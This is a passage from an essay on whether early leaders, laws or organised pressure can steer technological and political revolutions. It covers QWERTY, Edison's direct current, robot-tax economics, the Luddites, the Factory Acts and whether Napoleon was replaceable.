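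His evidence that it was wrong came mostly from a layout that August Dvorak and a colleague patented in 1932. In the 1940s the US Navy retrained a group of typists to use it, and the experiments suggested that faster work would repay the cost of retraining within ten days. *The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) reviewed the typing experiments and found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior. Dvorak was an efficiency expert in the wartime Navy, so its experiments were hardly independent. A government test in 1956 found no advantage in retraining typists on his keyboard. Liebowitz and Margolis also point out that early typing contests gave the makers of rival keyboards plenty of opportunities to show that theirs were better. They conclude that QWERTY is "at least among the reasonably fit".

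*Battle of the Keys* (2021) also cites a 2009 laboratory experiment in which the economists Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan looked for markets that stayed with an inferior product and found none. This is some evidence against such lock-in, though a small group in a laboratory can probably coordinate a change more easily than thousands of employers and typists.

Liebowitz and Margolis seem right that QWERTY has done little harm, but this does not refute David's account of why it survived. *Separating Myth from Probability* (Kay, 2011) found strong support for the view that particular historical circumstances shaped QWERTY's development. *Lock in, Path Dependence, and the Internationalization of QWERTY* (Kay, 2013) found that the layout was a highly efficient solution to the technical problems of its time. Both findings can be true. A layout that suited typewriters prone to jamming could survive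 after jamming stopped being a problem, because people had already learned it.

QWERTY has persisted for about 150 years, and another layout could plausibly have taken its place. Its persistence is much less significant, since typists can work well on either layout. It is also a poor example of steering, because Sholes was trying to stop a machine from jamming, more than a decade before touch typing made his layout hard to replace. His last patent, issued after his death in 1890, shows a different arrangement of keys, but he could not get people to move on from QWERTY.

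### Edison's direct current

Thomas Edison had a much stronger early position than Remington. His Pearl Street Station began supplying lower Manhattan with electricity in 1882. *Would Thomas Edison Recognize Today's Grid?* explains that he had to provide the generators, wires, capital, customers and technical standards as well as the lamps. Political Capitalism's *Edison to Enron* counts 375 electrical patents in his name. Cities still did not keep his system, so an early lead is not enough to set a technology's course.

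Edison used direct current, which always flows in the same direction and was hard to send over long distances. The power a wire carries is the voltage times the current, but the power it wastes as heat rises with the square of the current. At ten times the voltage, a wire can deliver the same power with a tenth of the current and a hundredth of the loss. Alternating current, which reverses direction many times a second, made this easy because one transformer could raise the voltage for transmission and another could lower it for the customer. Nobody had a comparably cheap way to change the voltage of direct current, so Edison's stations could serve only customers within about a mile.

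George Westinghouse, a manufacturer of railway equipment, began selling alternating-current systems in 1886. Edison's side responded by arguing that alternating current was deadly and, according to American Heritage, by promoting the first use of the electric chair to discredit it. Supporters of alternating current put on demonstrations too. Carlson (2019), in *Edison and Tesla's cutthroat 'Current War' ushered in the electric age*, describes the inventor Nikola Tesla standing on a stage at Columbia University in 1891 while 250,000 volts raced over his skin. Edison lost control of his company in a merger in 1892, and the merged firm, General Electric, also sold alternating-current equipment.

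Arthur's model suggests two reasons why the lead did not last. First, lock-in protects a technology only against rivals with a fairly small advantage. When A is 30 ahead in the worked example, even its natural supporters prefer it by only 20 units, so improving B by more than that would win over every new user. Cheap long-distance transmission was a very large improvement. Second, increasing returns were mostly local. A customer in Buffalo gained little from a direct-current network in Manhattan, so the competition partly started over in each new city.

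Switching also became cheaper. David and Bunn (1991), in *L'économie des passerelles technologiques et l'évolution des réseaux*, study the rotary converter, a machine that let a company generate alternating current at a distant plant and convert it for customers whose motors needed direct current. They credit the converter with helping alternating current expand and displace direct current. Owners did not have to scrap their old equipment at once, and a few buildings in New York still received direct current in 2007.

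Edison had a large effect on how soon people had electric light, and he might have kept his lead if he had adopted alternating current himself. His choice affected who led the industry much more than what kind of current it used. Alternating current eventually won, as Dafoe's view of competition would predict.

### Choosing the events

QWERTY lasted without anyone planning for it to, and Edison fought for direct current but lost. Early events can have lasting effects even if early leaders can't choose those events and know their results. Arthur's model provides no evidence that leaders can do this, because he assumed that both technologies were open to everyone and that nobody could manipulate the contest. The early leader in his model is whichever technology got more users by chance.

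Real technologies often have owners, or sponsors, who can cut prices or give away copies to build a lead. Starting from a tie in the worked example, a firm that added five adopters would raise its chance of winning from 50 to 75 per cent, and adding ten would guarantee that it won. The economists Katz and Shapiro found that an inferior technology with a sponsor can beat a better one without. If both have sponsors, the advantage goes to whichever technology will be better in the future. An early winner therefore has the most influence over the outcome when the rival technology has no sponsor.

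Technology companies have tried to put this into practice. The Santa Fe Institute's *W. Brian Arthur* quotes Eric Schmidt, who was chief technology officer of Sun Microsystems when it released the programming language Java in 1995: "We launched Java based on Arthur's ideas." Programmers still use Java widely, so the strategy seems to have worked for the language. It did less for Sun, which ran into financial trouble and sold itself to a rival, Oracle, in 2010.

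Nuclear power is a stronger example of a powerful early actor shaping a technology. Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, argues that reactors cooled by ordinary water came to dominate the market largely because the US Navy had adopted and developed them for submarines. This gave them a large head start when electricity companies began to want reactors, and they were entrenched before their rivals were ready. Cowan reports that engineers considered them inferior to other types, though as with Dvorak's keyboard, a mature technology is hard to compare with one that was never fully developed. The Navy had the means to change the outcome, and its influence has lasted for decades, but the effect on civilian power was largely a by-product of choosing an engine for submarines.

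To intend such an effect, a leader has to know which option will turn out best. That knowledge is scarcest at the beginning, when nobody has used the technologies much. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in 1980 that people cannot foresee the harm a technology will do while it is still easy to change, and that by the time they can see the harm, change has become expensive. Arthur's advice to influence the competition between technologies at the outset helps only a government that has already picked the right one.

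According to Stein's *What We Owe to the Future, William MacAskill*, MacAskill's partial answer is that people should leave later generations free to choose, because those generations will probably know more. This requires less foresight, since a leader can see that it is too early to commit without knowing which option is best. But it may require more control. Arthur warned in 1983 that it is hard for a government to keep two technologies with increasing returns in balance. A small subsidy will not revive the technology that has fallen behind, and a large one will drive out the one that is ahead.

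## The view that laws and organised pressure redirect a revolution

People who had no say in a technology at the start may still be able to force a change in it later. This is the central idea of *Power and Progress* (2023), a history of a thousand years of technology by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson. They argue that the people who control a new technology develop it to suit themselves, and that everyone else shares in the gains only by forcing them to change direction.

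They argue mainly against what they call the "productivity bandwagon", the assumption that machines which raise productivity also raise wages. An employer has a reason to pay more for workers if a machine increases what one extra worker would produce. But suppose a machine does the work of eight people in a workshop of ten. Output per remaining worker rises fivefold, yet the owner may have no use for a third worker.

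Most people today are still much better off than their ancestors. *Silicon Sovereigns* (Chesterman, 2026), a review of the book and two others, gives Acemoglu and Johnson's explanation that ordinary people in the first industrial countries banded together, contested elites' decisions about machines and working conditions, and made owners share the gains. They think this pressure weakened in the United States from the 1970s, and that companies then focused mainly on replacing workers and monitoring the rest. Chesterman doubts that today's unions and newspapers could repeat what their predecessors did. He treats the Hollywood writers' strike of 2023, which aimed to stop studios from replacing writers with AI, as a rare exception.

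Redirecting a revolution through laws and organised pressure takes less foresight than trying to set its course early, because people can wait until they see the harm. By then, as Collingridge warned, change is expensive, so the people who want it need enough power to make somebody pay for it.

### What makes one kind of invention profitable

Directed technical change is the theory that prices, market size and policy decide which kinds of technology people invent. Acemoglu (2002), in *Directed Technical Change*, gave the standard version. Imagine an inventor who can design a machine for unskilled workers or one for skilled workers. In Acemoglu's model, the profit from the first relative to the second is:

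(price of unskilled workers' goods ÷ price of skilled workers' goods)^(1/β) × (number of unskilled workers ÷ number of skilled workers)

Here β is the workers' share of the income from making the goods. The first term is the price effect. If a group is scarce, its products are expensive, so a machine that helps it make more of them is valuable. The second term is the market-size effect, which favours the larger group because more people can use the machine.

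The two effects pull in opposite directions. Which is stronger depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily the economy can replace one group's work with the other's. Once prices have adjusted, and before anyone invents anything new, relative profit is proportional to the ratio of unskilled to skilled workers raised to the power (σ − 1)/σ. If that ratio doubles, the profit from machines for unskilled workers changes as follows:

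| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Relative profit is multiplied by |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.41 |
| 4 | 1.68 |

When one group of workers can easily replace another, inventors therefore favour the group that has grown. Acemoglu uses this to explain why so many early factory machines let unskilled people do an artisan's work. English towns were filling with unskilled migrants from the countryside and Ireland, so such machines had a large market.

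In this model, nobody intends the direction technology takes. Inventors follow profit, and a law or a union can redirect them only by changing a price or the size of a market. *Power and Progress* gives more weight to the beliefs of the people in charge, which are harder to measure and test.

### Taxing robots or compensating workers

According to Acemoglu and Johnson, an American company that automates a task pays about a fifth of the tax it would pay if it hired people instead. They want to reduce the tax advantage of automation, tax digital advertising and deny patents to surveillance technologies. Chesterman considers it significant that they never mention public ownership.

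In *Steering Technological Progress*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2026) ask when a government should redirect innovation towards workers and when it should let innovators maximise output and compensate the losers. One of their examples is a tax on robots that can do everything a worker can. Their 2025 version sets out the algebra, and some invented numbers show how it works.

A hypothetical country has 100 workers and 100 units of capital. Its output is the square root of the product of two numbers, its units of capital and its total number of workers and robots. Without robots, output is 100, and each worker earns 0.5, which is what one more worker would add to output. If a robot costs 0.25, employers buy 300 of them, and no worker can earn more than 0.25. If a robot costs 0.05, employers buy 9,900, and no worker can earn more than 0.05.

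| | No robots | Robots at 0.25 | Robots at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers' income | 50 | 25 | 5 |
| Capital owners' income | 50 | 100 | 500 |
| Total, after paying for robots | 100 | 125 | 505 |

When robots cost 0.25, a tax of 0.25 on each one would make them too expensive to use and restore the old wage, but the country would give up 25 units of income. The government could instead tax the owners, who have gained 50, and give the workers the 25 they have lost. Redistribution is better as long as less than half the money is lost in the transfer. This is why Korinek and Stiglitz find that steering is more valuable when the safety net is less efficient.

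At a robot price of 0.05, keeping robots out would give up 405 units to save workers 45. Redistribution would then be better even if the government wasted almost 90 per cent of what it took. Korinek and Stiglitz likewise find that as technology devalues labour, the benefits of steering rise until a critical point and then decline, after which policy should rely more on redistribution. An early version of their paper (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2020) gives intelligent assistants that make people more productive as an example of innovation that helps workers.

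The economics leaves out the political problem that workers can strike for a better share only while employers need them. If nobody needs their work, they have to rely on votes or on the owners' goodwill. If steering keeps people employed, it may also preserve their power to demand redistribution later.

### Wages in Britain, 1780 to 1840

Robert Allen's finding that British wages lagged behind output is the main evidence that workers cannot count on wages rising in step with productivity. In a 2009 paper, he reported that output per worker rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages (wages adjusted for the cost of living) rose by only 12 per cent. Between 1840 and 1900, real wages grew faster than output per worker, rising by 123 per cent against 90 per cent.

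Historians disagree about both the figures and their meaning. Allen used a wage series by Charles Feinstein. Gregory Clark built a different price index, which showed real wages rising earlier and faster. Allen replied in 2007 that combining the best parts of the two still supported Feinstein's more pessimistic account.

Crafts raised a more fundamental objection in a 2022 paper. Workers judge their wages by the price of food and rent, but an employer compares those wages with the price of what the workers make. The two comparisons give different results because manufactured goods became much cheaper relative to food. Crafts found that wages measured against the prices of British output grew at about the same rate as productivity, and that labour's share of national income changed little, whereas Allen had found that profits' share grew at the expense of both labour and land.

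If Crafts is right, employers had less surplus for workers to claim, and cheaper bread would have helped workers more than stronger unions. Either way, sixty years of industrialisation did little to raise ordinary workers' real wages.

### The Luddites

Workers had few legal ways to ask for more. Parliament had banned trade unions in 1799 and 1800, and most men could not vote. The croppers of Yorkshire, who finished woollen cloth with heavy hand shears, began by petitioning Parliament to enforce a sixteenth-century statute that prohibited the gig mill, a machine that did part of their work. Parliament instead suspended the old laws on the woollen trade in 1803 and repealed them in 1809.

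In March 1811, stocking knitters in Nottinghamshire began breaking machines at night in the name of an imaginary leader, Ned Ludd. The machines were stocking frames, which had been invented more than two hundred years earlier and which the knitters used in their own work. They objected to employers who used wide frames to make shoddy stockings, hired people without an apprenticeship or paid less than the customary rate, and they often spared the frames of employers who did none of these things.

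In 1812 the movement spread to Yorkshire, where croppers smashed shearing machines, and to Lancashire, where crowds attacked mills with power looms. In April, defenders of Rawfolds Mill in Yorkshire fatally wounded two attackers. Later that month, Luddites murdered William Horsfall, a mill owner.

Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death. The government sent about 12,000 troops to the affected counties, more than Wellington took to Portugal in 1808, as the historian Eric Hobsbawm noted. In January 1813 the authorities at York hanged seventeen men. The last major raid, in 1816, destroyed the lace machines in John Heathcoat's factory at Loughborough, and Heathcoat moved his business to Devon.

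Some Nottinghamshire employers raised their rates for a while. A bill to regulate the knitting trade passed the Commons in a weakened form in 1812, but the Lords rejected it. In Yorkshire the croppers lost completely. According to the historian E. P. Thompson, the county's gig mills increased from 5 to 72 between 1806 and 1817, and its mechanical shears from 100 to 1,462. The Luddites had predicted fairly well what the machines would do to them, but they had no lasting way to stop it.

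### The Factory Acts

Campaigners had more success with the hours that people worked in the mills. Parliament passed a series of laws between 1802 and 1847, of which these were the most important:

| Year | Main limits | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| 1802 | 12 hours a day for pauper apprentices, mainly in cotton mills | Volunteers chosen by magistrates |
| 1819 | No children under 9 in cotton mills; 12 hours for those under 16 | Magistrates |
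| 1833 | No children under 9 in most textile mills; 9 hours under 13; 12 hours under 18 | Four government inspectors |
| 1844 | 12 hours for women; about half a day for children aged 8 to 12 | Inspectors, with doctors to certify ages |
| 1847 | 10 hours for women and for those aged 13 to 17 | Inspectors |

The first two laws had little effect because local magistrates were often friendly with mill owners and a worker who complained could lose his job. The inspectors appointed in 1833 worked for the national government and could enter a mill and prosecute its owner. Only four inspectors covered several thousand mills, and at first they could not establish a child's age, because England had no civil registration of births until 1837. Even so, the number of children under 13 in cotton mills fell by more than half between 1835 and 1838.

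The 1833 Act may not explain the whole decline in child labour. The economic historian Clark Nardinelli argued that better machinery and rising family incomes were already reducing the demand for child labour, and that the Act mainly sped up the decline. Still, the speed of the fall after inspection began suggests that enforcement made a large difference in those years.

Owners also looked for ways around the law of 1847. They kept their engines running for up to fifteen hours and brought women and young people in and out in shifts, so an inspector could hardly tell how long anyone had worked. In 1850 the courts ruled that this was legal. Parliament responded by fixing when the working day could start and end, in exchange for an extra half-hour of work. The limits did not apply to men, but most mills could not run without women and young people, so many men got a shorter day too.

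The economist Nassau Senior warned in 1837 that a ten-hour law would ruin the mills, arguing that they made all their net profit in the last hour of the day. Instead, the industry's consumption of raw cotton more than doubled between 1847 and 1860. Foreign competitors were still too weak to take much advantage of the shorter British working day, which gave Parliament more freedom than it might have had later.

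This was steering, because the campaigners wanted shorter hours and got them. They also left behind an inspectorate that lasted until it became part of a larger safety agency in 1975. But most of the workers who organised for the ten-hour day could not vote, so they needed allies such as Lord Ashley, an aristocrat who led the campaign in Parliament, and landowning MPs who had their own quarrels with the manufacturers. The Acts also changed how owners used their machines more than which machines they bought.

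### How war mechanised the farms

A shortage of workers can change which machines people buy. Voth, Caprettini and Trew (2022), in *Fighting for Growth*, studied this effect during the wars against France from 1793 to 1815. At their height, the army and navy took between 10 and 14 per cent of Britain's adult men. The navy alone grew from about 16,000 men to 160,000. Caprettini, in *Where have all the workers gone?*, quotes a report from Yorkshire in 1800 that farm wages had risen by 20 to 25 per cent as a result.

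Threshing, which separates grain from straw, accounted for about half of all farm labour between November and March. Andrew Meikle invented a threshing machine in the 1780s, but at first few farmers outside the north of England bought one. A witness from Buckinghamshire later said the machine could do in two months what had taken men ten months.

Voth and colleagues traced recruits through army records and the crew lists of 262 warships, and counted 4,875 machines in government surveys and newspaper advertisements for farm sales. They then divided England and Wales into about 2,600 equal areas. Areas that sent more men to war had more labour-saving machines. After allowing for other local differences, the researchers found no clear link between naval recruitment and machines such as turnip cutters, which created extra work by making more animal feed.

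That could be a coincidence, or the machines might have put men out of work and so driven them into the forces. To separate cause from effect, the researchers compared places by their distance from deep water. Large warships anchored in about 15 metres of water and sent boats ashore to recruit men, often by force. Among places within 15 kilometres of the coast, those nearer deep water lost more men to the navy but otherwise had no obvious reason to farm differently. In Norfolk, for example, the district of Smithdon was 2.4 kilometres from deep water and had 14 labour-saving machines, while neighbouring Clackclose was 39 kilometres away and had 7.

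Caprettini reports that, across all the coastal areas, doubling recruitment led to about one extra machine. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. The standardised estimates from sea depth are about three to five times the simple correlation. Voth and colleagues attribute this difference to gaps in the records, since they had crew lists for only about a third of ships and a precise home for fewer than a third of the sailors. In a 2026 summary, they say only that the evidence "suggests" a causal link.

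Threshing machines remained in use after the recruits came home. At the Royal Agricultural Society's competitions, held from the 1840s, more threshing machines came from areas with more wartime recruitment, and the average machine was more productive where more farmers had adopted them. Areas with many trained mechanics had also responded more strongly to the labour shortage. A temporary change in labour supply had a lasting effect on technology, as we would expect from Arthur's model if users improve a machine by working with it.

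The admirals were trying to beat Napoleon, not steer technology, but this still shows that the mechanism in the theory of directed technical change was strong enough to matter. It also presents a problem for Acemoglu and Johnson. The farmers responded to scarce and expensive labour by replacing it, and a union or a law that makes labour expensive could have the same effect. This happened in the cotton industry during a strike by skilled spinners in the 1820s. The strike led employers to ask the engineer Richard Roberts for a machine that could spin without them, and he patented his self-acting mule in 1825, although many spinners kept their jobs by supervising the new machines.

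Higher wages alone are therefore a poor way to get technology that assists workers. Acemoglu and Johnson's tax proposals are meant to make automation less attractive without making workers more expensive.

The threshing machines also provoked the most successful machine-breaking in British history. In 1830, farm labourers across southern and eastern England destroyed several hundred of them in the Swing riots. Caprettini and Voth found in an earlier paper that riots were much more likely in parishes where newspapers had advertised the machines. The courts hanged 19 rioters and transported about 500 to Australia, but Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded that threshing machines did not return on the old scale for years. Labour was cheap with the soldiers home, so farmers lost little by going back to hand threshing, while the croppers' employers would have lost far more by giving up their machines.

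### Why the landowners lost their lead

In 1780 British landowners seemed better placed than anyone to control the Industrial Revolution. Land was the main form of capital, and they dominated both houses of Parliament. They were not early winners, because they owed their position to farmland and not to the new machines, but they had plenty of money to invest in them. Their history is a reason to doubt that humans will keep control of an economy run by AI simply because they will own its capital, as some people now expect.

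New forms of capital grew much faster than land. A landlord could have sold his fields and invested in industry, but he could not easily buy a share of every promising mill, because most were partnerships and successful founders expanded by reinvesting their own profits. Landlords also found it harder to set high rents for mill owners than for farmers. They knew what a field of wheat would yield, so they could set a farmer's rent close to the most he could pay. But a mill owner knew far better than his landlord what a riverside site was worth, so he could keep much of that value for himself.

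Landowners could therefore get richer and still lose their dominance. Suppose they start with 80 per cent of a country's wealth and receive 40 per cent of all new wealth. When total wealth has grown tenfold, they own (0.8 + 0.4 × 9)/10, or 44 per cent of it. They are five and a half times as rich as before, but other people now own more than they do.

This explanation fits the aristocrats' declining share of wealth better than their loss of political power, and even their share of wealth fell slowly. Many aristocrats made a lot of money from the coal under their estates or the towns that spread over them. The historian W. D. Rubinstein found that landowners made up more than half of the richest people in Britain until about 1880.

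Landowners used Parliament to protect their income from grain, but only for a time. In 1815 they passed a Corn Law that kept out foreign wheat until the British price reached 80 shillings a quarter, a very high price. Manufacturers organised against the law, partly because expensive bread put pressure on wages. The prime minister, Robert Peel, repealed it in 1846, after the Irish potato crop had failed. Landowners suffered little at first, but in the 1870s railways and steamships brought cheap American grain to Europe, and British rents fell.

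Germany faced the same cheap grain and imposed a tariff in 1879. Its great landowners kept much of their influence until the end of the First World War. Governments could still decide whether to let the grain in, so cheap transport did not determine how landowners fared. By then, British landowners had lost much of their control over that decision. Parliament had extended the vote in 1832, after riots and mass protests, and did so again in 1867 and 1884. Later governments taxed large inheritances more heavily and, in 1911, ended the House of Lords' power to block laws indefinitely.

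Industrial growth helped cause the landowners' defeat by creating rich manufacturers and large towns that demanded representation. But growth alone did not produce the reform bills; other groups had to organise to defeat the landowners. To that extent, the defeat supports Acemoglu and Johnson. It also counts against the idea that early control of capital and Parliament is enough to set a revolution's course.

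### Whether wages would have risen anyway

One objection is that British workers eventually got higher wages and might have done so without any redirection. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen claims that 300 years of history prove that productivity raises wages. Chesterman replies that the claim is untrue and that Andreessen does not prove it.

Allen's own explanation gives the objection some support. He argued that the new technology required a great deal of capital, which raised profits and held wages down. Owners reinvested the profits, and by the mid-nineteenth century there was enough capital for wages to rise with output. In this account, wages could rise without anyone changing the direction of technology. The dates fit Allen's account better than Acemoglu and Johnson's. Wages began to catch up in the 1840s and 1850s, but most working men in the towns could not vote until 1867,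 and unions had no secure legal status until 1871.

Acemoglu and Johnson could reply that the Factory Acts show workers had some influence before they could vote, and that wage figures leave out the benefit of a shorter working day. The new tasks that Kishtainy credits with raising pay also mattered, but it is hard to attribute many of those jobs to organised pressure, because railways needed drivers and clerks regardless of who was in Parliament. The case for redirection is much stronger for hours and child labour than for wages.

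The objection also depends on how long people are willing to wait. Someone who started work in 1780 would probably have died before wages caught up. Even David Ricardo, the leading economist of the time, conceded in 1821 that machinery could harm workers. The link between productivity and pay can also weaken again. Kishtainy reports that real wages in many leading economies have been flat since the late twentieth century, even though productivity has risen.

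## Whether Napoleon controlled the revolution he inherited

British landowners lost control of Parliament over most of a century. In France, the groups that led the Revolution each lost power within about four years. Napoleon Bonaparte, who took power from the last of them in 1799, held it for more than fourteen years.

### Four governments in ten years

From 1789 the constitutional monarchists wanted Louis XVI to share power with an assembly elected by better-off men. The crown's debts took about half its revenue, so they seized the Church's land and issued paper money, the assignat, backed by that land. In 1790 they put the clergy on the state payroll and then demanded an oath of loyalty, which about half the parish priests refused. The oath turned many Catholics against the Revolution, including the king, whose cooperation a constitutional monarchy required. In June 1791 he fled Paris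 and was caught at Varennes, near the eastern frontier. The assembly kept him on the throne, but few people trusted him again. In August 1792, with a Prussian army about to invade, armed Parisians and volunteers from the provinces stormed his palace, and the assembly suspended him.

The Girondins, a loose group of deputies who led the new republic at first, had done more than anyone to start the war. Jacques-Pierre Brissot, their best-known speaker, expected it to expose the king as a traitor and spread liberty across Europe. He was right about the king, but in March 1793 the Austrians drove the French out of Belgium, and the French commander, a former ally of the Girondins, soon defected to them. A demand for 300,000 more soldiers set off a revolt in the Vendée, a strongly Catholic region in the west. Bread prices rose as the assignat, the revolution's paper money, lost value, but the Girondins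 resisted price controls. On 2 June Paris militiamen surrounded the assembly with cannon until it ordered the arrest of 29 Girondin deputies.

Maximilien Robespierre, a leader of the more radical Jacobins, had opposed the war. In early 1792 he said that nobody likes armed missionaries and warned that a victorious general could threaten liberty. He lacked the means to act on these warnings, and by the time he joined the government in July 1793, the war was more than a year old and he had to win it.

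The Jacobins wanted a democratic republic of virtuous citizens, but they put off their new constitution until peace came. A twelve-member committee enforced price controls and conscripted young men to build an army of about 750,000. Courts sentenced about 17,000 people to death. In June 1794 a victory at Fleurus, in Belgium, ended the danger of invasion, which had been the main justification for emergency rule. By then, Robespierre's government had executed several leaders of the Paris crowd and limited wages. In July, deputies who feared they would be executed next ordered his arrest, and too few Parisians turned out to save him.

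The men who overthrew Robespierre set up the Directory in 1795. They wanted a republic governed by property owners and safe from both royalists and the crowd. The paper currency, the assignat, became worthless, and in 1797 the government defaulted on two-thirds of its debt. It relied on money its generals extracted from conquered territory. When royalists did well in the elections of 1797, the directors used troops to remove them from the legislature. The next year they annulled the election of many Jacobins. By 1799 the Directory depended on the army for both money and survival.

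That year one of the directors, Emmanuel-Joseph Sieyès, began looking for a general to help him replace the constitution. He expected to control the new government himself. Within weeks of the coup, Bonaparte had changed Sieyès's draft to give himself, as First Consul, almost all executive power, and Sieyès retired with a large estate.

Napoleon then dealt with the problems that had brought down his predecessors. His victories led to peace with Austria in 1801 and with Britain in 1802. He centralised tax collection, policed Paris closely and had the loyalty of much of the army. He had far more control than his predecessors, but it depended on winning wars. In April 1814, with foreign troops in Paris, his marshals refused to go on fighting and his Senate deposed him.

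### Brinton and Skocpol

The American historian Crane Brinton thought that many revolutions follow a similar course, which he compared to a fever. In *The Anatomy of Revolution* (1938), he compared the French Revolution with the English one of the 1640s, the American and the Russian. In his account, moderates take over from the old regime and get the blame for shortages and defeats. Radicals, who are fewer but better organised, build rival bodies such as clubs and push the moderates out. They rule by terror until people are exhausted, and eventually a strongman restores order.

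The American Revolution fits this pattern badly. No radical party overthrew the moderates, there was no terror on anything like the French scale, and the victorious general, George Washington, resigned his command in 1783 and went home. Brinton recognised that America was only a partial case.

The sociologist Theda Skocpol gave parties and leaders a much smaller role in *States and Social Revolutions* (1979), which compares France, Russia and China. In her account, a monarchy that has to compete with richer or stronger states needs more tax, but its landed elite blocks reform. The government breaks down, and peasants who can organise in their own villages revolt. Whoever then wants to hold power has to build an army and administration strong enough to survive. She therefore thinks revolutionaries' ideas are a poor guide to what they create. The Jacobins, for example, wanted a free republic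 but greatly strengthened the central state.

Skocpol's theory fits the Iranian revolution of 1979 poorly. The Shah had not lost a war, oil revenue funded his government, and the uprising took place mainly in the cities. Skocpol conceded in 1982 that Iranians had deliberately made their revolution. Its leader, Ruhollah Khomeini, had called for government by clerics in a series of lectures in 1970, and he later established it. Revolutionaries can therefore sometimes get roughly what they planned.

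France fits both accounts well. Skocpol's helps explain why Napoleon inherited such a large army and a centralised state, and Brinton's helps explain why so many people were ready to accept a strongman. Neither explains what he chose to do with his power.

### Whether another general would have filled the place

In 1790, when Napoleon was an obscure lieutenant of 21, the politician Edmund Burke predicted that a popular general would one day win over the French army and become master of the country. Burke foresaw the position without knowing who would fill it, so perhaps it did not matter much that the man was Napoleon.

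In *Engels to Borgius*, a letter of January 1894, Engels wrote that it was an accident that Napoleon in particular became dictator. He argued that war had exhausted the republic and made a military dictator necessary, so without Napoleon "another would have filled the place". As proof, he offered a general rule that the right man has always appeared when he became necessary, citing Caesar, Augustus and Cromwell.

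Engels's examples cannot prove his claim, because they include only societies that found the man they needed. He would also need to look for societies that needed a dictator and never got one, and he gives no way to recognise them. In fairness, he was writing in a hurry and asked his correspondent not to weigh every word. He also made a more careful claim in the same letter. He wrote that accidents make history zigzag, but that its path runs closer to that of economic development over longer periods and wider fields. This resembles Dafoe's view that determinism holds better at large scales, and it would still allow Napoleon to have made a great difference for twenty years.

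The Russian Marxist Plekhanov developed the argument in more detail in his 1898 essay *On the Role of the Individual in History*. He supposes that a bullet had killed Bonaparte at the Battle of Arcole in 1796. He argues that other generals would have won less brilliantly, but France would still have won the wars of that time because it had the best soldiers in Europe. Property owners would still have wanted order, and Sieyès would have found another general, or "good sword", to restore it.

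The events of 1799 give this some support. Sieyès's first choice was General Joubert, who died at the Battle of Novi that August. (Plekhanov confuses him with another general, Jourdan.) Sieyès also considered Jean Victor Moreau, who was reluctant. Bonaparte was available only because the ship bringing him home from Egypt had slipped past the British navy. But Moreau's reluctance also weakens Plekhanov's argument. A general who did not want to govern might have left Sieyès in charge, giving France a different kind of regime.

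Plekhanov thinks Napoleon looks irreplaceable because of an "optical illusion". Once one general held power, the others had no chance to show what they would have done with it, so people credit Napoleon personally with power that came from his position. The old regime had similarly kept talented men from showing their ability. According to Plekhanov, in 1789 Ney and Murat were non-commissioned officers, Lannes was a dyer and Jourdan was a peddler. All four later became marshals of France.

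Plekhanov concedes that a more peaceful general might not have united Europe against him, and would then have died in his Paris palace instead of in exile on St Helena. In his account, the Bourbon kings would not have returned, and France would still have tired of military rule but might have got its liberal monarchy in 1820 or 1825 instead of 1830. He treats these differences as details that leave the general trend unchanged, which is reasonable if the question is which class would govern France. But the wars between 1803 and 1815 killed several million people, and if another general would have avoided most of those wars, it mattered a great deal who took power.

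Plekhanov did not think that people should wait passively for the inevitable. Suppose an event requires a certain amount of effort, and someone predicts it on the assumption that a skilled worker will contribute. If the worker hears the prediction and does nothing, the effort falls short, and the event may come later, less fully or not at all unless someone equally capable steps in. This is a good answer to Drago's question about why anyone should work for an inevitable outcome. It also weakens the case for substitution, because the result depends on whether an equal replacement exists.

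Leo Tolstoy went further in *War and Peace* (1869) and denied that commanders direct events even while in command. He compared Napoleon to a child who holds the straps inside a carriage and thinks he is driving it. In his account of the Battle of Borodino in 1812, Napoleon was too far away to follow the fighting, and his orders no longer suited the situation by the time they arrived. Tolstoy thought that historians remember the few orders that happened to match what followed and forget the rest. For instance, Napoleon spent years giving orders for an invasion of England that never took place.

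Tolstoy's argument is more convincing about battles than about the decision to go to war. He is right that an invasion needs hundreds of thousands of people to obey, but Germans and Italians would hardly have marched to Moscow in 1812 if nobody had ordered them to.

In *The Hero in History*, the American philosopher Hook (1943) answers the determinists. He recalls that William James teased one of them, Herbert Spencer, by asking whether another mother in Stratford would have produced a duplicate Shakespeare if the first had died in infancy. Hook thinks Engels in effect says yes. This is a little unfair, since Engels claimed only that a substitute would appear, "good or bad". But a bad substitute might well produce a different outcome.

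Hook distinguished eventful people from event-making ones. An eventful person happens to be in a position where a choice changes history, and needs no special gifts to make it. An event-making person changes history through unusual intelligence, will or character. The Spectator (1945), reviewing Hook's book, gave the Roman emperor Constantine as an example of an eventful man. His conversion to Christianity had vast effects, but he promoted the religion for political reasons and had none of the qualities of a hero. According to New World Encyclopedia's *Sidney Hook*, Hook thought that an individual can decide which path a society takes when more than one is open to it.

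Engels and Plekhanov may therefore be right that someone else would have taken power in 1799 if Napoleon had not, while Hook is right that whoever took power could change what came next. But Hook's distinction is about ability, and even an event-making person may fail to get the result he wants.

### Three of Napoleon's choices

A substitute would probably have shared some of Napoleon's choices and not others.

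In 1801 Napoleon signed the Concordat, a treaty with Pope Pius VII. The government would nominate bishops and pay the clergy, and the pope gave up the Church's claim to the land that the revolutionaries had sold. Any ruler of France had good reasons to want a settlement, because it would help calm the Vendée and reassure buyers of Church land. In 1795 General Lazare Hoche had already allowed Catholic worship in the west while he put down the revolt there. Another ruler in Napoleon's place would therefore probably have made some kind of peace with Catholics. A treaty with Rome is less certain, because many republican officers hated the idea, including Moreau, one of the men most likely to have ruled instead.

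The restoration of slavery is harder to judge. The revolutionaries had abolished slavery in 1794, after a huge revolt in the Caribbean colony of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti. In May 1802 Napoleon's government passed a law that kept slavery in colonies such as Martinique, which Britain was about to return and where abolition had never taken effect. His forces also restored it in Guadeloupe. Planters, merchants and colonial officials had pressed for this, and they would have pressed another leader in his place just as hard once peace reopened the Atlantic to French shipping.

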